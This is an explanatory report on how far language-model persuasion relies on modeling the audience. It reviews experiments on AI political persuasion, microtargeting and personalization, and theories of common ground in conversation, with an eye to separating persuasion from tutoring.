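# How much AI persuasion depends on modeling the audience, and whether that ability can be separated from tutoring and explanation

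## What audience modeling is and what it would mean to separate it

Audience modeling means inferring or storing facts about the person you are addressing and using them to choose what to say. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model produces each reply by continuing a text that includes everything the user has typed. This worries people who study elections and advertising, because a system that can tell whom it is talking to might pick the argument most likely to work on that person. But teachers depend on audience modeling, because an explanation that ignores what the pupil already knows usually fails. This raises the question of whether a model could lose the persuasive use of audience modeling and keep the educational one.

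Suppose a model does two jobs. First, it tries to persuade a grain farmer to support a carbon tax, which charges for fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release. She writes that she burns a lot of diesel at harvest and that every new tax ends up costing her. The model drops its opening material on sea levels, brings up schemes that return the revenue to households, and words its reply carefully because she sounds fed up. Then it explains photosynthesis to a nine-year-old who thinks that plants eat soil. It leaves out the word chlorophyll, starts from the child's idea about soil, and goes back a step when the child objects that air isn't food. The first job is realistic enough. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in which messages written by language models shifted attitudes on several policies, including a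 carbon tax.

### Four kinds of information, three routes

In both conversations, the model used all four kinds of information about the user. Stable traits are facts that change slowly or never, like the farmer's occupation and the child's age. Stated reasons and objections are what the person has said for or against something, like the farmer's diesel bill or the child's objection about air. Current knowledge covers what the person knows, doesn't know and has wrong. The farmer had never heard of a carbon tax that pays money back, and the child believed that plants eat soil. Momentary state is how the person is doing right now. The farmer was irritated, and the child was lost.

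Different tasks use different mixes of information about the audience. Public worry about microtargeting, the tailoring of a message to attributes such as age, party or personality, is about stable traits. Tutoring relies most on what the student currently knows. But answering a stated objection and correcting a stated mistake look very similar as operations on text. Both involve reading what the person just wrote, working out the belief behind it, and replying to that belief, so this is probably where persuasion and teaching are hardest to separate.

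Information about the audience can reach the model in three ways. A supplied profile is text given to the model before the conversation starts, such as a campaign's voter file or a school record. Stored memory is notes the system kept from earlier sessions with the same person. Inference from the conversation requires neither. If the farmer mentions harvest, for example, the model can probably tell what she does for a living.

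Almost any kind of information about an audience can come by any route, although a profile can't include the fact that a child got confused ten seconds ago. Readers therefore need to check what "personalization" means each time it appears. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave their models each participant's initial attitude score and written explanation of it, and in some versions added nine demographic and political facts. That profile mixes stable traits with stated reasons, so a result based on it can't be attributed to demographics alone.

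### How researchers measure persuasion

People disagree about what counts as persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) limits it to changing minds through reasons that a person can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) includes deception, capturing attention and building relationships. Most experiments measure how much a stated opinion changes after one text conversation, whether or not the model's claims were true. That measure covers much less than Linch's definition and is a little looser than Simon's.

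Hackenburg and Tappin's team used a typical design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. A participant reads a political statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They then have a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. Other participants, randomly assigned to a control group, have no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the first group's average final rating minus the control group's. One point on the scale is one percentage point (pp).

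Without the control group the number would mean little, because people who rate the same statement twice often give different answers for unrelated reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, which removes any effect of just spending a quarter of an hour with a chatbot. Their analysis also adjusts for the first rating, so that someone who started at 80 is not counted as having been moved there by the model.

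Conversations in the 2025 experiments moved people by about ten points. Simon compares this to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring wine.

Such a number supports only limited conclusions, because the effect fades and because changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. When the 2026 team surveyed participants again, a median of ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the effect on support for a petition with the effect on actually signing it and found the two uncorrelated, so a model that is good at shifting ratings of support is not necessarily good at getting people to sign.

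### How persuasive current models are

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college tuition that states offer their residents. In the first experiment, run in August 2025, some participants talked with a model and others watched a short video of a human advocate. On tuition, the conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, where the models argued against the increase, the conversations lowered support by 13.6 points and the video lowered it by 5.9. The 5.9 figure is less certain than the others because a technical fault blanked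 the minimum-wage video, so the team substituted an estimate from its own earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants.

These percentage points are a different unit from the points on the 0 to 100 scale. Chen and colleagues collapsed a five-point answer into support or no support, so 20.3 means that about twenty more people in every hundred ended up as supporters. On the uncollapsed scale, the same conversations moved people by 0.57 of a step, or about 14 percent of the scale's length. The change of unit therefore explains most of the apparent doubling in models' persuasiveness within a year, from ten points in the earlier experiments to 20 here.

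In the second experiment, in November 2025, the model always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent. The standard errors are three to five points, so the order of adjacent models could easily be reversed, though the ranking was the same on both issues. Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to argue from facts and evidence cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percent, while the same instruction appeared to make Claude and Grok more persuasive.

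None of this isolates audience modeling, because a conversation could persuade more than an advertisement just by containing more words. The chatbot in the first experiment wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, while a 43-second video has room for perhaps a hundred.

Two meta-analyses found little average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models directly with human persuaders. The pooled Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples, was 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, had reached a similar conclusion from 121 experiments on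 virtual assistants, robot journalists and other artificial communicators.

The 0.02 describes an older generation of systems. Hölbling and colleagues closed their search in May 2025, and the models in their sample run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the twelve effects come from one-shot messages, which people could not reply to. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes the larger effects in newer studies to their use of frontier models in live conversation. In the 2026 experiments, for example, such models moved opinion by 13 to 14 points and beat champion debaters.

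The effects also vary a good deal around the average, and about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling noise. When Hölbling and colleagues entered all the study features into one regression, effects were much larger for live conversation than for one-shot messages. But that regression estimated five such differences from twelve data points, and it also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, so their warning about overfitting should be taken seriously.

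The choice of studies matters too. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had an AI system carry out its own meta-analysis of nearly the same question. It chose eight studies, five of them shared with the human review, and calculated a g of 0.143. One of the eight was about which messages people preferred, not about persuasion. With so few studies to pool, "no difference" and "a small advantage for models" are both defensible readings of the literature up to 2025, and neither is much evidence about the systems of late 2026.

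### The personalization increment and what it misses

The personalization increment is the persuasive effect of a system with user information minus the effect of the same system without it. If a model moves people 10.4 points with a profile and 10.0 without one, the increment is 0.4 points. Both effects are measured against the same control group, which cancels out in the subtraction, so experimenters can directly compare participants' final ratings under the two versions. Supplied personal data adds little by this measure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the increment at 0.43 points.

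Most experiments of this type vary only the supplied profile. The arm they label non-personalized is still a live conversation in which the model reads everything the participant writes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey of the field, lists interactive dialogue and personalization as separate settings of a persuasive system. That division is reasonable, but it counts everything the model learns by reading the user as part of dialogue rather than personalization.

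The transcripts that Chen and colleagues published show how much a model can learn about a participant during a conversation. Their prompts contained no facts about the participant. In one conversation, a participant opposed the tuition policy, and the model asked whether the reason was the cost to taxpayers or something else. The participant named cost and the number of college places, and the model's next reply addressed both. In another, about the minimum wage, the model offered to work out an example and asked for the participant's state, household, weekly hours and wage. A few lines later it was building a comparison for a single parent of four in Birmingham, Alabama, who worked about sixty hours a week, which is more detail than most campaign files contain.

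Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Every combination of model and prompt averaged between 3.6 and 4.2 for responding directly to the user's earlier claims, so this strategy was close to universal. Asking about the user's situation varied far more, from 1.9 for Gemini 3 to 4.0 for GPT-5, both under the plain prompt. Higher ratings on both strategies were associated with slightly larger shifts in opinion. This is weak evidence of cause, because participants who were already being persuaded may have prompted the models to use these strategies more, and a human checker agreed only moderately with the ratings for personal questions. Gemini 3 was also about as persuasive as GPT-5, despite asking the fewest questions.

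A small gain from adding a profile could therefore have two explanations. Facts about the user may hardly matter for persuasion, or they may matter a lot but the participant's own messages (a median of 68 words in these experiments) may already give the model most of what it can use. Adding a profile to a live conversation can't show which is right. To find out, an experimenter would have to stop the model from using what the person types, which would make the conversation much less natural.

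### Three senses of "separable"

Separating persuasion from teaching might mean that one ability works without the other, and examples of that are easy to find. A program that tracks which fractions a pupil gets wrong can teach but could not sway a vote. The carbon-tax messages changed minds although Hölbling and colleagues coded them as not personalized. *Just the Facts (2026)* gives similar evidence from conversations about conspiracy theories, where only an instruction to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Such examples show that persuasion can work without a detailed picture of the listener. They don't show what happens inside a general-purpose model that has both abilities and can use a picture of the listener for either.

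A claim about internal machinery is stronger. As a language model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, some of which may encode facts about the user. If the model computes once that the user is about nine years old, and uses that result in both its explanations and its sales pitches, the two abilities share a part. If it computes the user's age separately for each purpose, an engineer could in principle remove one computation and leave the other. Whether the two abilities share a computation might well depend on the kind of information. For example, they might share an estimate of the user's age but not the handling of objections.

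Developers and regulators need the practical sense of "separable," in which a particular restriction reduces one ability and leaves the other largely intact. This report uses the word in that sense unless it says otherwise, so whether the abilities are separable always depends on the method. They can be separable without relying on separate machinery. For example, a company could switch off stored memory in political conversations and leave it on in lessons, using the same model for both. The company would then have to tell the two situations apart, which is difficult because explaining to the farmer how a carbon-tax rebate works is both a lesson and advocacy. Separate machinery would not guarantee success either, since a crude restriction can damage both parts.

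The effect of a restriction depends on which information it blocks. Hiding stable traits would remove the farmer's occupation and the child's age, but a tutor could still judge the level of the lesson from the child's remark about soil. Hiding what people say would block far more, including the wrong answers a tutor needs to see. Withholding a supplied profile is a milder restriction. It can remove at most the persuasive effect that the profile added, which in the 2025 experiments was roughly a twentieth of the average effect.

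Any test of practical separability has to measure how much the same restriction reduces both persuasion and learning. Persuasion is measured in points of opinion and learning in test scores, so the two losses can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead compare the share of each effect that remains, as long as they measure both effects before and after the restriction.

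## What theories of conversation say about speaking without a model of the listener

Decades before large language models existed, psychologists and linguists were arguing about how much a speaker needs to know about the listener. If using language depends on such knowledge, removing a model's knowledge of its user should damage nearly everything it writes, including lessons. But if speakers mostly talk from their own point of view and make corrections afterwards, much of a model's audience modeling might be removable without great harm. Experiments support both positions.

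### Why reference needs shared knowledge

Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) begins with Ann asking Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, by which she means *Monkey Business*. If they both read an early newspaper that listed *A Day at the Races*, and only Ann saw the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann has to know that Bob knows what is on. If Bob saw the correction too, and Ann noticed his red circle around it without his knowing, he will probably assume that she is asking about the film in the old listing. Each further twist that Clark and Marshall add requires another layer of knowing what the other person knows. The puzzle is that people ask such questions in a few seconds, even though no finite number of layers is enough.

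They answer that people look for one piece of evidence that establishes all the layers at once. If Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it, both can treat the candle as mutually known. An earlier mention in the conversation or membership of the same community can also provide this evidence. Common ground is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share.

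People can use common ground without reasoning through many layers of what one person thinks another thinks. Clark and Marshall suggest that reasoning beyond the fourth layer is easily disrupted. In one study they cite, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could cope with even the second layer, though children of six to eight mostly use phrases like "the movie" appropriately.

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people build common ground. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had the same twelve tangrams, which are abstract silhouettes made from a few simple shapes. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating who was sticking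 two arms out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater." Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth.

The matchers contributed a lot to this. They asked for more description on 36 percent of placements in the first round, but on only 3 percent by the sixth. An earlier experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer had found that descriptions get shorter with repetition only if the listener can respond. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore rejected what they called the literary model, in which speakers refer to things as if they were writing to distant readers.

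*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term "grounding" for the joint work of establishing that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as "uh huh," a relevant answer or continued attention. Both people also try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker who knows too little about the listener can offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the listener help fix it, which often takes less effort than perfecting the description alone. A speaker can therefore manage without knowing much about the listener at the start, provided the speaker can hear the reply.

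Bell argues in *Language style as audience design* (1984) that listeners influence how people sound as well as what they refer to. In New Zealand, some newscasters read bulletins for more than one public station from the same studios on the same day, and their style shifted consistently with the station. Because the reader and the task stayed the same, Bell attributes the difference to the audience. He also cites Coupland's recordings of a travel agency assistant, whose pronunciation changed with each client's occupational class. Her speech was almost as good a guide to a client's class as the client's own. Bell expects the person addressed to have the most influence, followed by other recognized participants and then by overhearers.

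Bell drew on accommodation theory, in which speakers shift their style toward the listener's to win approval. So some audience design is meant to make the speaker liked, whether or not it makes anything clearer, and that use of it is close to persuasion.

### The egocentric speaker

Keysar and Horton (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, disputed how early speakers take the listener into account. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Common Ground* describes their design. A participant describes an object, such as a triangle, to a listener. The participant also sees a second triangle of a different size, which the listener may or may not be able to see. When the listener can't see it, "the triangle" is enough to identify the object, but speakers in experiments of this kind often say "the small triangle" anyway.

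Keysar and Horton concluded that speakers first plan from their own viewpoint and then check the plan against common ground, the knowledge they share with the listener. Checking takes time and attention, so a hurried speaker may skip it. Barr and Keysar later described common ground as a "functionally distinct process" (quoted on the University of Edinburgh page) and placed it in a late adjustment stage.

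Keysar (1997) argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* that a fair test has to keep the speaker's information constant and vary only whether the listener shares it. The falling word counts in the tangram task don't meet this standard, because by the sixth round "the ice skater" is short and familiar to the director himself, who might use it with anybody. A change of partner gives better evidence. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that when speakers who had settled on labels with one partner turned to a newcomer, their descriptions got longer again. The speakers still knew the short labels, and only the listener's knowledge had changed. This shows that people adapt to what a partner knows, but not whether they do so early or late.

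The replies mostly concern timing. Galati and Brennan (2010) contrast egocentric-first planning with a constraint-based account, in which information about the listener is one of several influences on an utterance as the speaker plans it. Brennan and Hanna (2009) argued that adaptation can come very early when the relevant fact about the partner is simple and already known. Clark and Krych (2004) object instead that Keysar and Horton's account is "unilateral," because the speaker designs each utterance without the listener taking an active part.

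The mistake speakers make in the triangle experiments also does little harm, because listeners can usually still tell which object "the small triangle" refers to. Speakers who are careless about an unnecessary adjective may be much more careful about a word the listener has never heard, so the experiments don't show that a doctor plans every sentence as if the patient were another doctor.

Ordinary memory might explain some of how speakers adapt to their listeners, without any special mechanism. Horton found, according to the University of Edinburgh page, that information people associated with a partner came to mind more readily when they dealt with that partner. For example, seeing a friend may bring back the words you used with that friend last time.

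These accounts predict different kinds of damage if listener modeling disappears. On Clark's view, reference would suffer. Descriptions would never get shorter, phrases like "the other one" would be misunderstood, and listeners would keep asking for clarification. On Keysar and Horton's view, speakers would stay fluent but would no longer adjust their initial wording to suit the listener. Trouble would appear wherever the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, as in every lesson. A constraint-based theorist would expect the damage to depend on which facts about the listener were lost, and would expect restoring one simple fact to repair much of it.

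Audience modeling would be hardest to remove cleanly if the memory account is right, because adaptation would then come from the same memory that tracks everything else in the conversation, leaving no separate part to take out. A distinct adjustment stage would be much easier to target. These theories describe people, though, and a language model might work in either way or in neither.

### A speaker in one equation

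The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, makes the cost of blindness easy to calculate. A speaker wants to convey a meaning *m* and chooses among possible utterances *u*. The probability of choosing a given utterance is

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α(log L(m | u) − cost(u)))

L(m | u) is the probability that the listener recovers *m* from *u*. Cost reflects effort, such as the length of the phrase. α sets how strongly the speaker favors better utterances. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the best utterance. If cost is zero, each utterance gets a weight of L(m | u)^α.

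A doctor with α = 4 might choose between a technical term and a plain paraphrase. A colleague understands the term with probability 1.0 and a patient with probability 0.2. Both understand the paraphrase with probability 0.7, perhaps because it is a little vague. With the colleague, the term gets a weight of 1 and the paraphrase 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the doctor uses the term about 81 percent of the time (1/1.24). With the patient, the term's weight drops to 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, and the doctor uses it less than 1 percent of the time.

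If the doctor cannot tell who is listening and knows only that half of all listeners are colleagues, the term works with an average probability of 0.6 and the paraphrase with 0.7. The doctor then uses the term 35 percent of the time with every listener. A doctor who knew nothing about any listener would have no L to put in the equation and could only choose between the two by tossing a coin.

| What the doctor knows | Uses the term with a colleague | Uses the term with a patient | Colleague understands | Patient understands |
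|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the listener is | 81% | under 1% | 94% | 70% |
| Half of listeners are colleagues | 35% | 35% | 81% | 52% |
| Nothing about any listener | 50% | 50% | 85% | 45% |

A blind speaker has to compromise, however carefully it chooses its words. With a very high α, the doctor would always use the paraphrase, and 70 percent of each group would understand. Patients would do as well as they would with a doctor who knew who was listening, but three in ten colleagues would miss a meaning they would have understood from the technical term. If more than 62.5 percent of listeners were colleagues, the doctor would always use the term instead, and four in five patients would not understand.

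The coin toss seems tolerable only because both candidates in the example are sensible. Real speakers choose from thousands of words, nearly all of which would convey the wrong meaning to any listener.

Feedback changes the numbers a lot. If the blind doctor starts with the paraphrase, notices when it fails, and then tries the technical term, every colleague understands by the second attempt. So do 76 percent of patients, if the two attempts succeed or fail independently. Starting blind then adds a turn to three conversations out of ten, which is a fairly small drawback. But a doctor who notices a failure has learned something about this listener and is no longer blind.

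The equation rewards only understanding, whereas a persuader wants agreement. A model of persuasion could replace L with the probability that the listener agrees. This probability must be related to the probability of understanding, because people are seldom convinced by an argument they can't follow, but the two depend on partly different facts. For example, knowing a voter's party may help a good deal in predicting whether she will want a rebate, but it hardly helps in predicting whether she will understand the word.

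### A typical listener and this listener

The middle row of the table describes a speaker who has a model of listeners in general but not of the specific person they are addressing. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2022) make the same distinction between adjusting to a listener as a member of a linguistic or cultural community and adjusting to a specific partner's needs from moment to moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise distinguishes common ground shared by particular individuals from common ground shared by whole communities.

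Clark and Marshall picture memory as two books. The encyclopedia records what everyone in a given community knows, with chapters for communities such as Americans, Californians and psychiatrists. The diary records what happened to its owner, including who was there and who said what. Suppose Ann tells Bob her theory about the Marx brothers at a party, then turns to her cousin Charles. Charles may share most of their encyclopedia chapters, but he didn't hear the theory, so she has to explain it again from the beginning.

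A speaker's knowledge of what groups of people know is not completely separate from their memory of experiences shared with the listener, because the speaker has to work out which groups the listener belongs to. When a stranger introduces himself to Ann as a psychiatrist at a Palo Alto hospital, she can assume he knows what people in several groups usually know, such as psychiatrists and people who work in Palo Alto. A supplied profile of age, occupation and political party works in much the same way, letting the model assume what people in the user's groups usually know or want. A transcript of the conversation is closer to a speaker's memory of experiences shared with the listener.

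To speak fluently, a speaker needs only a model of the typical listener. People understand newspapers and road signs whose writers have never met them, and the newscasters Bell studied adjusted their speech to audiences they couldn't see. Language models learn from huge amounts of text written for strangers, so a model with no information about its user should still write clear prose at a suitable level.

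Holding a conversation requires a model of the particular listener, even if that model starts out almost empty. Without the earlier messages, a system couldn't determine what "it" referred to, whether it had already explained a word, or which step had confused the user. Hiding those messages therefore restricts a system much more than withholding a user profile does.

### How well language models build common ground

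Early chatbots mostly behaved as if common ground already existed. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 human conversations, divided equally between emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative from the same conversation history. GPT-4 then counted follow-up questions, requests for clarification and acknowledgments such as "I see." On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain these.

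The size of the gap depended on the task. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6 percent of messages, compared with 12.0 percent for the teachers. But it asked for clarification in only 0.6 percent, compared with the teachers' 3.8 percent. Fundraisers asked follow-up questions about five times as often as the model.

Shaikh and colleagues put part of the blame on preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers that people rate highly, but their figures for Mistral, an open model, are mixed. In emotional support, the preference-trained version asked fewer follow-up questions than the version before it (16 percent of messages against 20) but gave more acknowledgments (19 percent against 12). Prompting alone raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions in those conversations to 42 percent, well above the 28 percent for humans. So the gap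 in follow-up questions, at least, came from a tendency that instructions could change.

Some models newer than GPT-3.5 do ask questions, as GPT-5 did in the persuasion experiments by Chen and colleagues. But grounding also requires the model to use what the two parties have established.

*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested that other half with a variant of the tangram game. Brennan, who co-wrote the 1991 chapter on grounding, was one of the researchers. In 2001, she and Calion Lockridge had recorded ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds each. The recordings had never been published, so no model could have trained on them. Seven models that handle both text and images read the transcripts and tried to pick out, from a set of thirteen pictures, the ten that the director was describing,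 in order.

The human matchers had made no errors in any round. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46 and 77 percent, depending on the round and the pictures, and no open model did better than 43 percent. But the matchers, unlike the models, could ask questions, so human overhearers are a fairer comparison. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, which used different materials, people who only listened got about 80 percent right in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got 68 to 73 percent. The best model scores are in that last range or slightly above it.

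None of the models improved consistently as the same pair went on describing the same objects, which is more telling than their scores. When GPT-4o received all four transcripts together, its accuracy on the last round of baskets fell by 26 points, and telling it the right answers after each round made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, in which models that could process human language didn't spontaneously make their own language more efficient over repeated turns the way Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors had.

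Some of the errors must have come from poor vision or from losing track of a long transcript, not only from trouble with common ground. Accuracy changed with the arrangement of the pictures, and GPT-4o scored 16 points higher on dogs when it saw one complete description at a time. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Still, models of roughly that generation moved opinions by about ten points in the 2025 British experiments. Answering an objection in the user's last message requires much less common ground than remembering which basket two people agreed to call rectangular three rounds ago. The kind of persuasion those experiments measured may therefore require only a limited model of the listener, based on their most recent messages.

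## Experiments on written messages tailored to personal traits

A single written message is the simplest setting for testing whether personal facts help a persuader. The reader can't reply, so anything the writer knows about them must come from a profile, which researchers can supply for some readers and withhold for others. Some teams found that tailoring to traits works, while others found that tailored messages were no more persuasive than a good message written for everybody. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared tailored messages with different alternatives.

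### Targeting before language models

In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) estimated Facebook users' personalities from their Likes and showed them ads written to match. People clicked and bought more when the ad matched their personality. According to Stillwell (2017), one of the researchers, a company needs only one Like to target customers effectively. But Facebook's software selects who within an audience sees each ad, favoring people it predicts are likely to respond. A difference in clicks can therefore come from who saw the ad as well as from its wording.

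Psychologists had been testing the same idea in surveys and laboratories. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 702 such tests, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching a message to its audience and the message's success. That correlation accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in how people respond.

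Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, studied campaigns that choose among ready-made messages by age, gender and party. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, more than 5,000 people saw either plain facts, the message that earlier testing had picked for people like them, a random message from the same set, or the message that had worked best with the public as a whole. On immigration, the targeted message beat both the random one and the one that had worked best overall. Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, put the gain on a single issue at 70 percent. But the benefit differed a lot between the two policies tested, and it was smaller still in a second experiment. Targeting on one attribute also worked as well as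 targeting on several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," apparently referring to the use of many attributes at once.

Targeting can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a policy. The economic argument moves Republicans by 6 points and Democrats by 4, and the moral argument moves them by 5 and 3. Republicans are easier to move either way, but the economic argument works better in both parties, so the campaign should send it to everyone and doesn't need to know their party. Now suppose the moral argument instead moves Republicans by 3 and Democrats by 5. If the parties are the same size, sending each its better argument moves people by 5.5 points on average, half a point more than sending everyone the economic argument.

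Researchers call this kind of difference between groups effect heterogeneity. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of personal data in live debates, acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether it is common enough to exploit. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or receiver.

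A second attribute has to pass the same test among people who share the first. If party determines which argument to send, age matters only if older and younger Republicans would respond best to different arguments. Party, ideology and moral values also overlap, so a campaign that knows one of them learns little from the others. Finer targeting also makes each message's effect harder to estimate. If a campaign tests its messages on 4,000 people and splits them by party, it has two groups of about 2,000. Splitting them further by gender and three age bands leaves twelve groups of about 333. The estimate of each message's effect within a group becomes roughly two and a half times as uncertain, so the campaign will often choose the wrong message by chance.

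### The first studies of messages written by models

The best-known studies used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Their findings about those models' skill are only of historical interest, but their designs still matter because newer studies reuse them.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Most used the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads written by GPT-3, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and rated on a scale which was more effective. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extravert ad by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness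 had similar effects, but agreeableness had none. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 tests of this kind were statistically significant.

Only the last study compared tailored messages with a generic version. The team invited back 297 people whose personality scores it already had, and GPT-3.5 wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on their most unusual trait. People who first saw a tailored Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and they were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When the same people rated both versions, the gains fell to 0.24 points and $58. For sneakers, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

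Simchon and colleagues took ten real British political ads from Facebook, used a language model to score how much each would appeal to people high in openness, and had 440 people and then 804 more rate how persuasive the ads were. Ratings dropped by 0.07 to 0.08 on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of distance between the reader's openness and the ad's. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The drop was 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which narrowly missed significance, so the automated tailoring had less effect than the variation already present in real ads. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored ads.

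Simchon and colleagues estimate that going from a typical mismatch between an ad and its reader's traits to a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates the ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, and the experiments didn't measure opinions on the issue itself.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, did measure opinions, in a far larger sample. In their experiment, 8,587 American adults reported ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for one of four political positions. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their own attributes, some read one based on false attributes, and others read one written without a profile. A control group read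 nothing. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to be as persuasive as possible in every version and, when it had a profile, to use it without mentioning it.

Generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and falsely tailored ones by 3.12. Correct tailoring therefore reduced the effect by 1.37 points relative to generic messages, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a range from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9, which rules out a large benefit from tailoring but not a small one. Each extra attribute changed the effect by 0.13 points, also indistinguishable from zero, and using nine attributes worked no better than using one.

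Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may depend little on who is reading. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' beliefs poorly, or may have reduced each group to its most typical member, so that its tailored messages seemed stereotyped. Matz and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave ChatGPT several traits at once. It wrote a separate sentence for each of openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, rather than a message for a person who had all three.

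Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. They compared a generic message, a message tailored using information from the start of the survey, and two conversational approaches, and predicted that the generic message would be the weakest. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they might well have missed a one-point gain.

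### Donations, live advertisements and imagined futures

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used a newer model, GPT-4.5, and gave participants real money to donate. Each person read six short social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People and the model had written the posts in three versions: one generic, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone with nearly opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

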